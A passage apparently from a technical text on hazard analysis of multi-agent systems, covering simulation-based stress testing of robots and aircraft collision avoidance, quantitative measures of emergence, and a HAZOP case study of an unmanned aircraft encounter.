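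| Safety criterion | Robots never block the fire door for more than ten seconds |

The program should check the safety criterion at every time step, because a door that was blocked for a minute may be clear again by the end of the run. The model also needs a clock for this criterion, since a snapshot cannot show how long the door has been blocked.

The first runs should contain no injected deviations. If the robots jam anyway, the hazard is emergent. If they jam only after a deviation, the analyst can remove that deviation and repeat the run with the same random numbers to see whether the jam disappears.

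*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, gives a small example of why many simulation runs are necessary. A robot stops when someone enters the monitored area around it, but it needs the time of two human steps to do so. It stops in time for a person who walks straight towards it, because they spend two steps in the area, but a person who comes round the side spends only one step there and reaches the robot while it is still moving. An analyst could spot this on paper, but it would be much harder if the stopping time varied with the robot's speed and posture and the person could also lean across the monitored area.

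### Which behaviours to give the agents

In a simulation, agents can only produce hazards that their rules allow. Blom, Stroeve and Bosse (2013), in *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis*, worked out which rules a model of air traffic needs. They started with 525 distinct hazards, which earlier work had condensed from a database of more than 4,000, many of them from brainstorming sessions with pilots and controllers. For a random half of the 525, they looked for "model constructs", reusable pieces of an agent model that could reproduce the hazard. They took 13 constructs from existing air-traffic safety studies and 11 from a university group's models of human behaviour, then devised 14 more for the remaining hazards.

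| Constructs available | Hazards modelled well | Modelled partly | Not modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 58% | 11% | 30% |
| 24 | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| 38 | 92% | 6% | Under 3% |

The claim that 38 constructs cover more than 97% of the hazards comes from the last row. The figure includes hazards that the constructs cover only partly, and it rests on mental simulation rather than computer runs. It is also high partly because Blom and colleagues devised the last 14 constructs to fit the leftover hazards, and ten of those serve only one hazard each. They set aside the other half of the list for later validation.

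The 97% figure shows that agent-based models can represent a very wide range of known problems, including tired pilots, wrong weather forecasts and controllers who trust a system too much. It does not mean that a simulation would discover 97% of the hazards in an operation, because somebody had already thought of every hazard on the list.

The most useful construct, which applies to 41% of the hazards, gives each agent its own picture of the situation, including what it believes about the other agents. Errors then spread between agents in a way that Blom and colleagues compare to a game of Chinese whispers. In a model of the hospital, each robot should therefore act on the last position it received from another robot, which may be out of date, rather than on the true position.

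An analyst can also leave a hazard out of the model and estimate its effect on the risk separately. This keeps the model simpler, but the analyst may miss any emergent behaviour that the hazard triggers.

### Choosing the runs

On a grid, the analyst chooses several values for each parameter and runs every combination. This can locate a boundary, such as jams beginning somewhere between 25 and 30 robots in a two-metre corridor. With 16 fleet sizes, four corridor widths and five stopping distances, there are 320 combinations. If each needs 100 runs because the nurses move at random, the total is 32,000, and each further parameter multiplies it. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal bands and draws one value from every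 band. This covers each range evenly with far fewer runs, but does not test every combination.

Random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, chooses the conditions for each run according to how often they occur in reality, so it can estimate how often an event will happen. Estimating the rate of a rare event takes many runs. If 1,000 simulated days pass without a jam, the analyst can be 95% confident only that the chance of a jam is below about 3 in 1,000 per day, which could still mean one jam a year.

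Aircraft pose a harder problem because an event with a probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters to measure, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then weighting the results to correct for it. If a sharp turn happens in one encounter in 1,000 and the simulator raises this to one in ten, each near-collision after such a turn counts as only a hundredth of one. The estimated near-collision rate is still only as accurate as the assumed frequencies of these conditions. For aircraft, researchers estimated the frequencies from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, but nobody has comparable data for robots in hospital corridors.

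The analyst can also have a program search for failures. The program uses the result of each run to choose the next one, so it can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach.

| How to choose runs | What the result can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | A boundary | Overlooks whatever happens between the chosen values |
| Random sampling | A rate | Needs very many runs and realistic frequencies |
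| Search for failures | An example | Gives no rate, and finding nothing does not prove safety |

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a search for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. A second program acts as an adversary and controls the disturbances, which in this case are the ways pilots fly when they have no instruction to follow. It uses reinforcement learning, and its reward has three parts:

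- a bonus if the run ends in a near-collision, meaning that two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it does not
- a score at every step that is higher when the disturbance is more likely

The adversary uses the penalty to detect when it is getting closer to a failure. It also needs the likelihood score because failures are almost always possible. An oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, but an engineer learns little from that. The score is the logarithm of each disturbance's probability density. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure has the highest total.

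ACAS X came as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see. The adversary therefore chose only the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, and returned to a promising situation by replaying the same seeds from the start.

Lee and colleagues found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. These figures are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting positions that made a near-collision likely and the adversary then steered towards one. In a separate comparison with two aircraft and equal computing time, random sampling found no near-collisions.

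One failure with three aircraft is a clear case of emergent behaviour. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while the other two fly above or below it. In the simulation, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The simulated sensors had no noise and the pilots obeyed their instructions, so there was no fault to trace, and a table of pairs would not have shown the problem. However, the ACAS X developers already knew about this hazard before the search found it.

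The method can also compare two systems by searching for cases where one fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 runs in which ACAS X had a near-collision but the older system, TCAS, did not, and 39 runs with the opposite result. An engineer could use the same comparison to check whether a software update for a robot fleet introduces new jams.

Katz and colleagues list later uses of the method on driverless cars and language models. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it in connection with ships.

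### Simulated people beside robots

Huck used a simulated worker as the adversary. Huck planted a safety flaw in each of six robot workplaces and let the worker walk, lean and reach in different ways until a collision exceeded the force limit for the affected part of the body. In one workplace, two robots stood side by side, each with its own laser scanner. The worker could enter through one robot's scanner field and reach across to the other robot before it stopped.

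A risk score guided the search. In Huck's main example, the score is zero while the robot is slow, rises as a person approaches a moving robot, and is highest in a forceful collision. Random search and guided search each had 60 attempts of up to 320 runs. Random search missed the planted hazard in seven attempts, and guided search missed it in one. In that attempt, guided search settled on a mild collision on one side of the robot and never found the dangerous one on the other side.

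In a workplace where a person and a robot assemble a gearbox without safeguards, random search found more of the unsafe action sequences than guided search did. When Huck added a light curtain and made it respond faster, unsafe sequences became rarer and guided search found more of them. Random runs are therefore a sensible start for a new design, followed by guided search once the obvious hazards are gone.

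Huck planted the flaws, so these experiments compare search methods fairly but do not show that simulation finds hazards experienced engineers would miss.

### The two-layer method

Even a simple worker has too many possible behaviours to simulate them all. Huck's worker could choose from 36 movements at each of up to eight steps, which gives about 2.8 trillion full-length sequences. Huck therefore developed a method that first uses a simpler model to narrow the choice.

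In the first layer, state machines describe the worker, the robot and the safety rule. Software then derives every sequence of events that would break the rule. Because the state machines don't specify how soon the robot stops after someone enters the scanner field, these sequences include ones in which it stops too late. Leaving timing open produces false alarms, but the analysis misses fewer hazards.

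In the second layer, a detailed 3D simulation runs the worker's part of each sequence at different speeds and positions. The robot reacts according to its own program, which may or may not prevent the collision.

At a workstation with a button that overrides the scanner, the first layer reduced 17,441 possible sequences to 22. For the gearbox, it reduced 366 to 83. The simulation confirmed that 45 of those 83 were unsafe without the light curtain and 13 were unsafe with it. Some of the others may be unsafe at speeds Huck did not try. With the same number of simulation runs, the two-layer method found more unsafe sequences than random or guided search in all three workplaces tested.

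The two-layer method also missed 11 unsafe sequences that the other searches had found in the gearbox workplace without the light curtain. In one of them, the worker reached for a part and accidentally pressed the robot's start button with an elbow. The state machines contained no such event because nobody had thought of it, so even a complete search of them could not have found it. The 3D simulation revealed it because its model of the worker included an elbow. An analyst who uses the two-layer method should therefore save some runs for behaviour outside the list. Huck suggests letting the second layer depart from the listed sequences.

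### When the simulation misleads

A simulation with agents that are too simple can make a group look safe. Huck notes that in tests of a mobile robot, the other agents may be just moving obstacles. That is enough to test braking, but a nurse modelled as an obstacle never pushes a stalled robot aside or wedges a door open. Lee and colleagues assumed that pilots always obey the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed air traffic control instead of the conflicting instruction from TCAS. A simulation in which pilots always obey TCAS could not have reproduced this accident.

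A search can also earn a high reward without finding what the analyst wants. In another of Huck's studies, a simulated worker tried to provoke collisions with a mobile robot. One version of the search rewarded the total risk over the run. Because a collision ended the run, the worker learned to cause repeated near-misses instead. Rewarding only the highest risk in each run almost eliminated this behaviour.

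Errors and omissions in the simulator are harder to correct, because a search for failures will find them as readily as design flaws. In some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. The simulator left out the traffic alerts that real pilots would have received well beforehand. In another case, it was unclear whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions. An analyst should replay every reported failure and check whether it could happen outside the simulator.

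Some failures are real but unavoidable because the task cannot be done. To identify these, AIProbe, a tool by Mehta and colleagues, also gives each test task to a separate planning program. If the planner succeeds where the tested agent failed, the agent is at fault. If the planner fails too, the tool attributes the failure to the task. For a group of robots, the planner would have to control all of them together, since a fleet can easily clear some jams that no single robot could.

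Newer tools find more failures, but they do not make the simulator more accurate. CREAD, the tool in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), divides the search among several cooperating programs that create disturbances, check them and explore new ones. With CREAD, failures rose from 12 to 52 per 100 simulated highway scenarios, though the results at a roundabout were less clear. Because these scenarios were chosen to provoke failures, 52% is not an estimate of how often the system would fail in ordinary driving.

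Testers often speed up a search by replacing the real system with a simplified stand-in. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) warns that differences between the two can make testing much less effective, and proposes correcting the stand-in as results from the real system arrive. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses many runs of a stand-in and a few tests of the target system to predict which scenarios to test next. In trials with driving, robot arms and four-legged robots, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

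Real tests are also needed to check the simulator. During the development of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters. According to Katz and colleagues, the team used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools, and the flights also exposed several performance problems. Such flights have to keep the aircraft safely apart, so they can check the simulator in ordinary encounters but not in near-collisions, which matter most.

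## Measuring emergence in numbers

The grid of simulations for the hospital corridor came to 32,000 runs, far more than anyone could watch. An emergence measure reduces each run to a number. The analyst calculates it from trajectories, the recorded states of the agents over time, to see how far the group's behaviour differs from that of its members or from a reference. The number could help to pick out runs worth examining, find the group size at which behaviour changes, or compare two designs. Picking out runs is the most demanding use because the number has to be reliable for a single run, whereas the analyst can average over hundreds of runs for the other two.

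### How fast small differences grow

The largest Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which a tiny difference between two starting states grows. To estimate it, the analyst runs a simulation twice with the same random numbers, but moves one robot slightly before the second run. The estimate is

λ = ln(*d*ₜ / *d*₀) / *t*

where *d*₀ is the gap between the two runs at the start and *d*ₜ is the gap after time *t*. If the gap grows from 1 metre to 20 metres in 30 seconds, the exponent is ln(20)/30, or about 0.1 per second. The gap then doubles roughly every seven seconds. An analyst who knows a robot's position to within a centimetre could be a metre out after 46 seconds.

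The exponent is defined for an infinitely small gap followed for a very long time, so a gap of a metre gives only a rough estimate. Starting with a millimetre, measuring while the gap is still small, and averaging over many starting positions gives a better one. The gap also cannot grow larger than the building. If it stays at 20 metres for the rest of a 300-second run, the same formula gives only 0.01 per second.

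A change in the sign of the exponent can reveal a threshold. In the earlier example of the Millennium Bridge, the critical number was 200 walkers. If a small sway on the empty bridge dies away at a rate of 0.05 per second, the exponent is −0.05. It rises to −0.025 with 100 walkers, to zero with 200 and to 0.025 with 300. An analyst who had a simulation but no formula for the critical number could find it by adding walkers until the exponent turned positive.

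In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied three simulated agents that had learned to push a box together. They calculated how much each agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly. Which agent had the most influence depended on whether the group was pushing straight ahead, turning the box or avoiding an obstacle. This calculation requires access to the agents' trained controllers, which rules it out for most fleets with several manufacturers.

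### Order from disorder

People can often see at a glance that a group has organised itself. Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006), in *Quantitative Emergence*, wanted machines to recognise this automatically, and defined emergence as the formation of order from disorder. They based their measure on Shannon entropy, which is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of robots in state *i*, such as heading north. Entropy is highest when all states are equally common. Headings spread evenly over eight directions have an entropy of 3 bits, and headings split evenly between two have 1 bit.

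*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives the measure as

emergence = *H*ₘₐₓ − *H* − Δ*H*ᵥᵢₑw

The first term is the entropy at the start, which is that of an even spread if the analyst knows nothing more specific. The second is the entropy at the end. The last term corrects for a change in how the analyst describes the robots. For robots that settle from eight directions into two, the score is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2 bits. If the analyst only switched from eight compass directions to four, the entropy of an even spread would drop from 3 bits to 2 without any robot turning, and the last term would cancel this drop.

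The entropy of the headings does not depend on where the robots are, so two convoys that pass each other safely in a wide corridor score 2 bits, as do two equal groups that meet head-on at a fire door and block it. *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata* objects more generally that entropy ignores the differences between kinds of organisation. An analyst can calculate separate scores for position, speed and heading and plot them together as a "fingerprint". The position score would pick up the crowd at the fire door, but also robots parked at their chargers.

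Fisch, Janicke and colleagues (2010), in *Quantitative Emergence*, refined the approach by using divergence, which measures how far one distribution differs from another. A common version is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p* is the distribution in the run and *q* is the reference, for example a month of normal operation. Suppose that 40% of robots normally head east, 40% west, 10% north and 10% south. One afternoon, 10% head east, 10% west, 40% north and 40% south. The entropy is about 1.7 bits in both cases, so the drop in entropy is zero, but the divergence is 1.2 bits.

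A state that no robot occupies in the run adds nothing to the sum, by the convention in TU Delft's *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If a single robot enters a state that never occurred in the reference, however, the divergence is infinite, so the analyst has to give every state at least a small share in the reference. The reference also needs to come from safe operation. If the fire door was often blocked during the reference month, a blocked door will score as normal.

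Divergence can also help when the analyst cannot look inside the machines. Tomforde, Kantert and Sick (2017), in *Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime*, propose a divergence measure based only on what an outsider can observe, chiefly the messages between agents. Their earlier measure compared a graph of the links agents could use with a graph of the links they did use. It counted the links that appeared in only one graph and divided by the number of agents. If ten trucks could use 45 links and used 15, the result would be 30/10 = 3. This required knowing which messages mattered, and it assumed that agents formed stable relationships and sent nothing superfluous. The newer measure is meant to avoid these assumptions, but every message must still be visible. It would miss the jam in the hospital corridor, where the robots detect one another and stop without exchanging messages.

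Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because the same change can raise one and lower another. In *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013), emergence rises with entropy, and self-organisation is 1 minus emergence. When the robots settle from eight directions into two, emergence by this definition falls from 1 to a third. The paper also notes that its measure of self-organisation does not show where the order comes from. Robots that move in two directions because the corridor has walls would score the same as robots that formed lanes by themselves.

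### The whole and its parts

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, look for something about the group that predicts its future better than the individual members do. Their criterion uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

Ψ = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ′) − Σ *I*(*X*ʲₜ; *V*ₜ′)

*V* is a variable that describes the group, such as its centre, and *X*ʲ is the state of member *j*. The first term is the information that *V* carries about its own future. The second is the sum of the information that each member's state carries about *V*'s future.

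One of their examples concerns parity, meaning whether the number of agents in a given state is even or odd. For instance, two robots, A and B, meet head-on in a corridor with a north lane and a south lane. They block each other when they are in the same lane. Every second, they either both change lanes or both stay put, with equal probability.

| Lanes of A and B now | Lanes a second later, equally likely | Blocked |
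|---|---|---|
| North, north | North, north or south, south | Now and later |
| South, south | North, north or south, south | Now and later |
| North, south | North, south or south, north | Never |
| South, north | North, south or south, north | Never |

If all four starting positions are equally likely, knowing only A's lane or only B's lane gives no information about whether the robots will be blocked. Knowing whether they are blocked now gives 1 bit of information, which is enough to tell whether they will be blocked. The score is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If the pattern held only 90% of the time, the score would be about 0.53 bits. The score describes the rule the robots follow, so it is the same whether a particular pair gets stuck or passes safely.

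The criterion needs a time series for every member and a suitable group variable. The analyst compares only two variables at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the number of members. A score above zero establishes emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it, but a score of zero or less is inconclusive.

They tested the measure on a well-known simulation of ten flocking birds, using the centre of the flock as the group variable. The score was positive when the birds avoided one another moderately. When they did not avoid one another at all, they circled in a rigid formation and the score was negative, although the flock was plainly acting as a group.

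Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, explain this as double counting. Suppose ten robots move in lockstep, and each robot's state carries the same 1 bit about the group's next state. The group variable carries this bit too, but the formula subtracts it once for each robot, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Sas and colleagues correct for this by adding back the information that all members share, here nine times, which brings the score to zero. They applied the correction to the simulated flock and to schools of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, which another team had filmed in a tank.

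| Group | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flock, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated flock, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simulated flock, strong avoidance | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Schools of ayu | −0.01 | 0.98 |

They ran each simulated flock 20 times and used 10,000 frames, just over eight minutes of film, from each of six schools. The original scores for the rigid flock had a standard deviation of 1.65, so some single runs could easily have had the opposite sign from the average. The correction reduced the standard deviation to 0.21.

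The corrected scores agree better with what people see. Sas and colleagues judged the scores by this standard, and had expected positive scores for the fish because the schooling is visible to the naked eye. However, further corrections for information shared by smaller subgroups reversed the original ranking, giving the rigid flock a higher score than the moderate one. An analyst comparing two fleet designs could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on how many corrections they applied.

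Erik Hoel's effective information compares descriptions of a system at different levels of detail. Suppose a doorway has three clear states and one blocked state. A clear doorway moves at random among the three clear states, and a blocked one stays blocked. If the analyst starts the doorway in each of the four states equally often, its current state carries 0.81 bits of information about the next. If the analyst records only "clear" or "blocked" and starts in each equally often, the figure is 1 bit. The coarser description is more informative, which Hoel calls causal emergence. Rosas and colleagues object that the approach depends on strong assumptions that real systems rarely satisfy. It also requires a lot of data, because the analyst has to start from every joint state of the group.

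### A test with language-model agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the criterion of Rosas and colleagues to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total overshot in one direction and then the other. The group variable was the difference between the total and the target.

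Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. One contained only the rules, one gave every agent a personality, and one also told the agents to think about what the others might do. Riedl checked the scores against those from data shuffled to remove any real coordination between the agents.

Taken together, the results had a probability below 10⁻¹⁶ of arising by chance alone. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a score that was significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. A weak effect in each group can add up to strong evidence across 600 groups. The method can therefore establish that a type of group coordinates, but it can't identify which run an analyst should read.

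Riedl measured how well three agents' combined guesses predicted the group's next error, as a stand-in for the group's stability. This measure was close to zero with the first two prompts and much higher when agents thought about one another, but overall success rates did not differ significantly. Riedl also calculated synergy, the information agents carry only jointly, and redundancy, the information each carries separately. Neither alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better.

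In further tests with the model Qwen3, some agents got stuck in endless reasoning loops as they tried to make sense of the group's feedback. An agent that never finishes reasoning makes no guess, so there is no trajectory to score.

### Interference in large swarms

Some measures start from the group's task. Harwell and Gini (2019), in *Swarm Engineering Through Quantitative Measurement of Swarm Robotic Principles*, simulated up to 16,384 robots that collected objects and carried them to a nest. They measured how much work the swarm lost because robots were busy avoiding one another, after deducting what the same number of robots would lose to the walls if each worked alone. They then compared two swarm sizes:

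θ = *L*(*N*₂) − (*N*₂ / *N*₁) × *L*(*N*₁)

*L*(*N*) is the work that *N* robots lose to interference. If 32 robots lose work worth 40 objects and 64 robots lose work worth 100, then θ = 100 − 2 × 40 = 20. A positive value means that interference has grown faster than the swarm. If the 64 robots lost work worth only 70 objects, θ would be −10, which would mean that the swarm scales well.

Harwell and Gini turned θ into a self-organisation score and tested three controllers, averaging 50 runs of 10,000 seconds for each. With two of the controllers, the score first became negative at about the swarm size that collected the most objects. Designers could use this to decide when to stop enlarging a swarm, and a safety analyst could use it to decide where to look for jams. The third controller, which made robots wander at random until they found an object, scored low at every size, but its results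 suggested that it would collect the most objects in very large swarms.

The formula that Harwell and Gini print for their score cannot produce negative values, although they report some, so θ itself is safer to use. To calculate it, the analyst needs the group's output and the time each robot spends avoiding others, measured at several group sizes and for a single robot. These figures are easy to get from simulations, but a hospital is unlikely to run its fleet at 15, 30 and 60 robots just to obtain them.

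### Measuring a named behaviour

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* argues instead that emergence depends on what an observer perceives and already knows. It describes how an observer gets from trajectories to a named behaviour, rather than giving an overall score. The observer calculates a few "markers", such as average speed, and decides which values count as the behaviour.

One example is milling, in which agents move around in a circle. Its markers are an average speed above zero and a "circliness" of zero. Circliness is the difference between the farthest and nearest agents' distances from the centre, divided by the nearest distance. If the farthest agent is 6 metres from the centre and the nearest is 4 metres, circliness is (6 − 4)/4 = 0.5. Real robots never form a perfect circle, so the observer would have to allow some tolerance, perhaps up to 0.1.

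For the hospital corridor, the marker could be the time since the fire door was last clear, and "blocking" could mean any value above ten seconds. This is the safety criterion from the simulation, and it identifies the hazard more reliably than any emergence score would. But it works only for behaviours that somebody has already named. Clustering trajectories can suggest others, as a later section explains.

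### Whether a high score marks a hazard

The analyst has to decide what to measure before interpreting a score. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) acknowledges that its theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to calculate redundancy. It recommends justifying these choices and checking whether the result holds under different ones. Fully decomposing the information is also impractical for six or more variables, so analysts often examine agents in pairs and may miss an effect that requires three agents.

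*When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* (Gershenson and Heylighen, 2003) shows that the level of detail can even determine whether entropy rises or falls. Suppose half the robots in a hospital are in one room of the east wing and half are in one room of the west wing. Later they are all in the east wing, spread evenly over four rooms. Entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0 if the robots are counted by wing, which means they have become more ordered, but it has risen from 1 bit to 2 if they are counted by room, which means they have become less ordered.

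Missing data can mislead too. Galla and Gühne (2011) found in *Complexity measures, emergence, and multiparticle correlations* that some measures of complexity can increase when parts of the system are left out. With such a measure, a run could score higher just because one robot's log was lost.

Small samples can make a system look more ordered than it is. Six robots can face at most six directions, so with eight possible directions their entropy cannot exceed 2.6 bits, and the order measure is at least 0.4 bits however they scatter. Small samples also inflate mutual information. Two unrelated variables with eight possible values each will appear to share about a third of a bit, on average, after 100 observations. In the criterion of Rosas and colleagues, this error can occur once for every member and lower the score. Riedl reduced the problem by sorting guesses into only two categories,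 which needs less data but discards the difference between a slightly high guess and a very high one.

Even with plenty of data and sensible variables, each kind of measure can give a high score to harmless behaviour and a low score to a hazard:

| Measure | Harmless behaviour with a high score | Hazard with a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of differences | A robot takes another corridor and arrives just as safely | Every starting position leads to the same jam |
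| Drop in entropy | Robots form two orderly lanes | Robots block a fire door while facing in all directions |
| Whole minus parts | A loose flock moves smoothly around an empty field | A fire door stays blocked for the whole recording |
| Interference | Robots in a crowded depot lose time by giving way to one another | Robots rush past patients without losing any time |

The blocked door scores zero because a variable that never changes carries no information about its future. The criteria can also miss the hazard from the ten quarry haulers, which blocked the haul road by all leaving to charge at once. Riedl and Rosas point out that synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. If every hauler's battery level predicts the departure equally well, the original criterion gives a negative score and the corrected one gives zero.

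An analyst should therefore never dismiss a run because its score is low. A high score may still be a good reason to read a run, but it is unclear how good, because Sas and colleagues, Riedl, and Harwell and Gini do not report how many hazards their measures would detect or how many false alarms they would raise.

An analyst could test a measure of emergence in a simulation without much difficulty. Suppose robots block the fire door in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the analyst reads the 100 runs with the highest scores. If these include 15 of the 20, the detection rate is 75%. The other 85 are false alarms, or about 9% of the 980 harmless runs. Reading 100 runs at random would turn up only two blocked doors on average, so the measure would save a lot of work even though most of its alarms were false. A fair test would use hazards that the person choosing the measure did not know about, because anyone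 who already knows about the fire door can program the simulation to check it.

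## A worked case of two aircraft avoiding each other

Clive Downes of BAE Systems and Paul Chung of Loughborough University combined a HAZOP, a simulation and an emergence measure. They studied an unmanned aircraft that must keep clear of other traffic. The work ran from 2010 to 2013 and led to four conference papers, all with the main title *Hazards in advising autonomy*, and a doctoral thesis by Downes. In the first paper, Downes, Chung and Morris (2010) modelled how an aircraft gets its safety certificate. Downes and Chung (2011) then introduced an encounter between two aircraft, which they later called a "toy-problem".

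Aviation authorities expect unmanned aircraft to endanger people no more than piloted ones do. They worry most about collisions with aircraft that have people on board.

### Choosing a pair of methods

The aerospace industry's guidelines for safety assessment, ARP 4754A and ARP 4761, rely on fault trees and similar methods, which need a probability for every failure. They do not mention HAZOP. In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, Downes and Chung ranked six pairs of methods by how well each pair covered 16 features, such as failure rates, human error and complex dynamics. STAMP is the accident model behind STPA, and FMEA here includes fault trees. Function failure analysis (FFA) considers how each function could fail.

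| Pair | Points for features covered | Deduction for features missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP and STAMP | 64 | 18 | 46 |
| STAMP and FMEA | 58 | 30 | 28 |
| HAZOP and FMEA | 55 | 27 | 28 |
| STAMP and FFA | 52 | 36 | 16 |
| HAZOP and FFA | 52 | 36 | 16 |
| FMEA and FFA | 48 | 48 | 0 |

The bottom pair makes up most of a conventional aerospace assessment. Downes and Chung admit that the ranking is somewhat subjective. It is also sensitive to weighting, since the top three pairs would tie at 37 if failure rates counted double. The winning pair scored nothing for failure rates or for the phase of the mission. The later work tried to fill both gaps by adding a column for the phase of flight to the HAZOP table and using repeated simulation to supply probabilities.

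### The encounter

The unmanned aircraft is flying through uncontrolled airspace in marginal visibility, towards a landmark where pilots report their position. A light aircraft is heading for the same landmark at the same height, and its pilot is unaware of the conflict. The safety constraint is that the two aircraft must stay at least 500 ft apart horizontally. The hazard is a horizontal separation below 500 ft, and the accident would be a collision.

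In the simulation, Downes and Chung gave the other aircraft, which they call "non-cooperative", only two goals: to hold its heading and to obey the Rules of the Air. The unmanned aircraft has three layers of behaviour:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Heading | Steers back to the original course |
| Rules of the Air | Gives way or holds course, depending on who has right of way |
| Emergency | Turns away from the traffic when a collision is imminent |

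Rodney Brooks introduced this arrangement in robotics as the "subsumption architecture". When the emergency layer acts, its turn replaces the one the rules layer chose. Real avoidance software might be structured quite differently, but Downes and Chung wanted to record what the aircraft should do rather than how a programmer would achieve it.

The rules layer uses the British Rules of the Air from 2007. An aircraft gives way to traffic on its right, and two aircraft that meet head-on both turn right. An overtaking aircraft must keep clear, and whoever has right of way holds course and speed. Downes and Chung turned these rules into rates of turn, in degrees a second:

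| Other aircraft | Destination to the left | Ahead | To the right | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the left | 0 | 0 | 3 right | 6 right |
| Head-on | 24 right | 6 right | 12 right | 24 right |
| On the right | 24 right | 24 right | 6 right | 12 right |
| Overtaking | 3 left | 0 | 12 left | 6 left |

The table is implemented as a fuzzy controller, which blends neighbouring entries when a situation lies between two of them. Some entries are loose interpretations of the rules. For example, an aircraft with traffic on its left has right of way and should hold its course, but it turns if its destination is to the right or behind it.

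In the model, the unmanned aircraft can also misjudge the distance to the other aircraft or react too late. Downes and Chung set upper and lower limits for each kind of error, rather than programming a tracking system to produce the distance error. The aircraft detects the threat only if every estimate is within its limits. An analyst can then increase the error until detection fails, even to a negative distance, which puts the other aircraft on the wrong side of the encounter.

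### The row for NO avoidance manoeuvre

For the HAZOP, Downes and Chung used seven guide words: NO, WRONG, EARLY, LATE, LESS, MORE and CONFLICTING. They applied them to data, direction, distance, speed and thrust, and to the command to manoeuvre. The row for NO, slightly shortened, is:

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Phase of flight | En route |
| Airspace | Class G, which is uncontrolled |
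| Event | Approaching the reporting point at the edge of controlled airspace |
| Inherited hazard | The other aircraft breaches the minimum separation |
| Guide word and command | NO avoidance manoeuvre |
| Cause | The unmanned aircraft fails to detect the other aircraft |
| Consequence | It does not manoeuvre to avoid it |
| Assessment | Safety not assured; likelihood extremely remote |
| Action by the aircraft | Avoid others by at least 500 ft, without relying on air traffic control |
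| Design action | Fit a collision avoidance system that prevents closer separations |

The first four entries are more specific than those in an ordinary HAZOP, and they matter because a missed detection is more dangerous near a landmark where aircraft converge than in empty airspace. The last two are weak because the remedy for a collision avoidance system that fails to detect traffic is to fit a collision avoidance system, and the row gives no reason for judging the likelihood "extremely remote".

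In the next step, which borrows from STPA, the analyst looks for more specific causes. The analyst takes one deviation, such as NO manoeuvre, and asks what flaw in each part of the control loop could produce it. For example, a sensor might miss the other aircraft, the stored picture of the traffic might be out of date, or the emergency layer might fail to override the others. The analyst then sets a safety constraint for each flaw and lists the design decisions needed to enforce it. The reference numbers go into both the HAZOP table and the diagrams, so that a reader can trace a design decision back to the flaw it addresses.

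Downes and Chung added to the standard control loop the behaviour layers and what the aircraft perceives of its surroundings. They also connected the loop to a second one for the other aircraft. This connection matters more for emergent behaviour, because the separation between the aircraft depends on what both of them do.

The published table was unfinished. It linked "NO manoeuvre" to three flaws but gave safety constraints for only one of them. That flaw had five constraints, four of which still had "TBD" in place of a design decision.

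### Nine degrees apart

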